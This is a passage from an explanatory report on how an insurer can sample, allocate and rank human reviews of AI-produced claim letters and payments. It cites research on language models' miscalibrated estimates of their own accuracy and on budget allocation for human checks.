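The insurer would do best to allow about 12 minutes, if reviewers don't spoil more payments when they have longer. The model won't suit every task, because more time doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know the policy well enough to recognise the error. The insurer can check whether more time helps its reviewers by giving some of them longer in the seeded-error test.

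Reviewing some letters may be worthwhile even though reviewing all of them isn't. At the insurer's costs, a letter is worth checking if it has more than about a 6.4% chance of being wrong. If software could pick out a fifth of the letters with an error rate of 8%, the insurer would gain about $0.38 from each review. The other letters would have an error rate of only 0.5%, so the insurer could send them without review.

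Such a system works only as well as the software identifies doubtful letters. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. The models' average estimates of their own accuracy, inferred from how often they passed a decision to a person, ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

An average can hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments.

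Instructions can help a model decide when to ask a person. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking, and had it reason for longer, it made the right choice in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%. But they also told it how accurate a prediction was likely to be in each case, which a firm often wouldn't know. They also tested mostly small models, and newer ones may be better at judging their own accuracy. An insurer should test the software on past letters with known errors before relying on it to choose which letters people read.

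### Sharing out a limited number of checks

A firm with many tasks can't take a large sample from each of them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide a fixed budget for human checks when AI provides a cheap but imperfect answer for every item. Their aim is to estimate an average for each task as accurately as possible, such as the share of customer calls that staff handled badly. The best number of checks for task $q$ is proportional to:

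$$\sqrt{\frac{w_q\,A_q}{c_q}}$$

Here $w_q$ is the task's importance and $c_q$ is the cost of one check. The difficulty $A_q$ is the variance in people's answers that the AI's answers don't predict. It is high when people's answers vary a lot and the AI predicts them poorly.

Suppose the insurer can make 300 checks across car and home claims, which are equally important and cost the same to check. The difficulty is 0.16 for car claims and 0.04 for home claims. Checks should be allocated in proportion to the square root of difficulty, so car claims should get 200 and home claims 100. With this two-to-one split, 270 checks would give the same overall accuracy as 300 divided evenly.

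A firm doesn't know the difficulty of each task in advance, so the method estimates it from the results of the checks. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, each task first received three checks. Each further check went to the task with the greatest expected improvement in accuracy for the money, with a bonus for tasks whose difficulty was still uncertain. Every result updated the estimates, so a firm would not need a separate pilot study.

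In a simulation with 100 tasks, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer checks to match the accuracy of dividing them evenly. On a real survey of 68 questions, where a language model had predicted each respondent's answers, the reduction was at most 4.5%. With fewer than about 1,650 checks in total, or 24 per question, dividing them evenly was more accurate.

The adaptive method started poorly mainly because, on questions with only two possible answers, the first few people sometimes all answered the same way. The question then looked settled, and the method gave it too few further checks. The same thing could happen to a firm looking for rare errors, for example if the insurer's first few letters were all correct. A firm with only a few hundred checks should probably divide them evenly, or according to importance and cost, and consider the adaptive method once it has many more.

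Better estimates don't correct individual mistakes. To choose which outputs to review, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking them by the chance that they are wrong, multiplied by how easily a reviewer could fix them and how much the error matters, then divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which they had made wrong on purpose, and limited review to 20% of the answers.

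Ranking by risk alone found almost as many wrong answers as the new method. But the new method found more that could be fixed, so 71.6% of the wrong answers remained after repairs, compared with 88.1% when ranking by risk alone. The test used no human reviewers and counted an answer as repaired if the correction followed directly from the source data.

The new ranking also left more error in place when Park and colleagues weighted each wrong answer by its seriousness, because some serious errors were hard to fix. That would make it a poor way to choose which of the insurer's payments to review. A reviewer who suspects a mistake can hold a payment back without knowing the right amount, and the test did not count that benefit. For payments, it makes more sense to rank by the loss a reviewer could prevent per hour, whether by correcting the payment or stopping it.

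### Measuring again after a change

The insurer's results apply only to the model, instructions, permissions, reviewers and claims it had at the time. A new model could make fewer mistakes overall but more of the kind that reviewers miss, so 600 clean payments from the old model aren't evidence that the new one is reliable. Raising the payment limit increases the possible loss from an error, even if the error rate stays the same.

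McKinsey reports that firms often need to adjust their agents every couple of days, so repeating every test after each change would be impractical. For small adjustments, the insurer could run the new version on a stored set of past claims with known answers. It could draw a new random sample and seed errors again only when it adopts a new model, raises the payment limit or adds a different kind of claim.

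Tasks without regular review still need ongoing sampling, in case a supplier changes the model. If the error rate rose from 2% to 10%, a monthly check of 50 letters would find five errors on average, and almost certainly at least one. A rise from 2% to 3% would be very hard to detect in one month, but it wouldn't justify reviewing every letter.

After an upgrade, the insurer may be able to review less, but if it does, it shouldn't expect fewer errors to reach customers. In Lijo's model, reviewers who know the true error rate spend less time on each output as the AI improves, so the same share of outputs goes out with an error until the AI is good enough to need no checking. Lijo presents this as a prediction, and his experiment with an AI reviewer didn't test it on people. To get fewer errors as well as faster work, an insurer would have to keep some of the review time it could have saved,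 or make errors easier to find.
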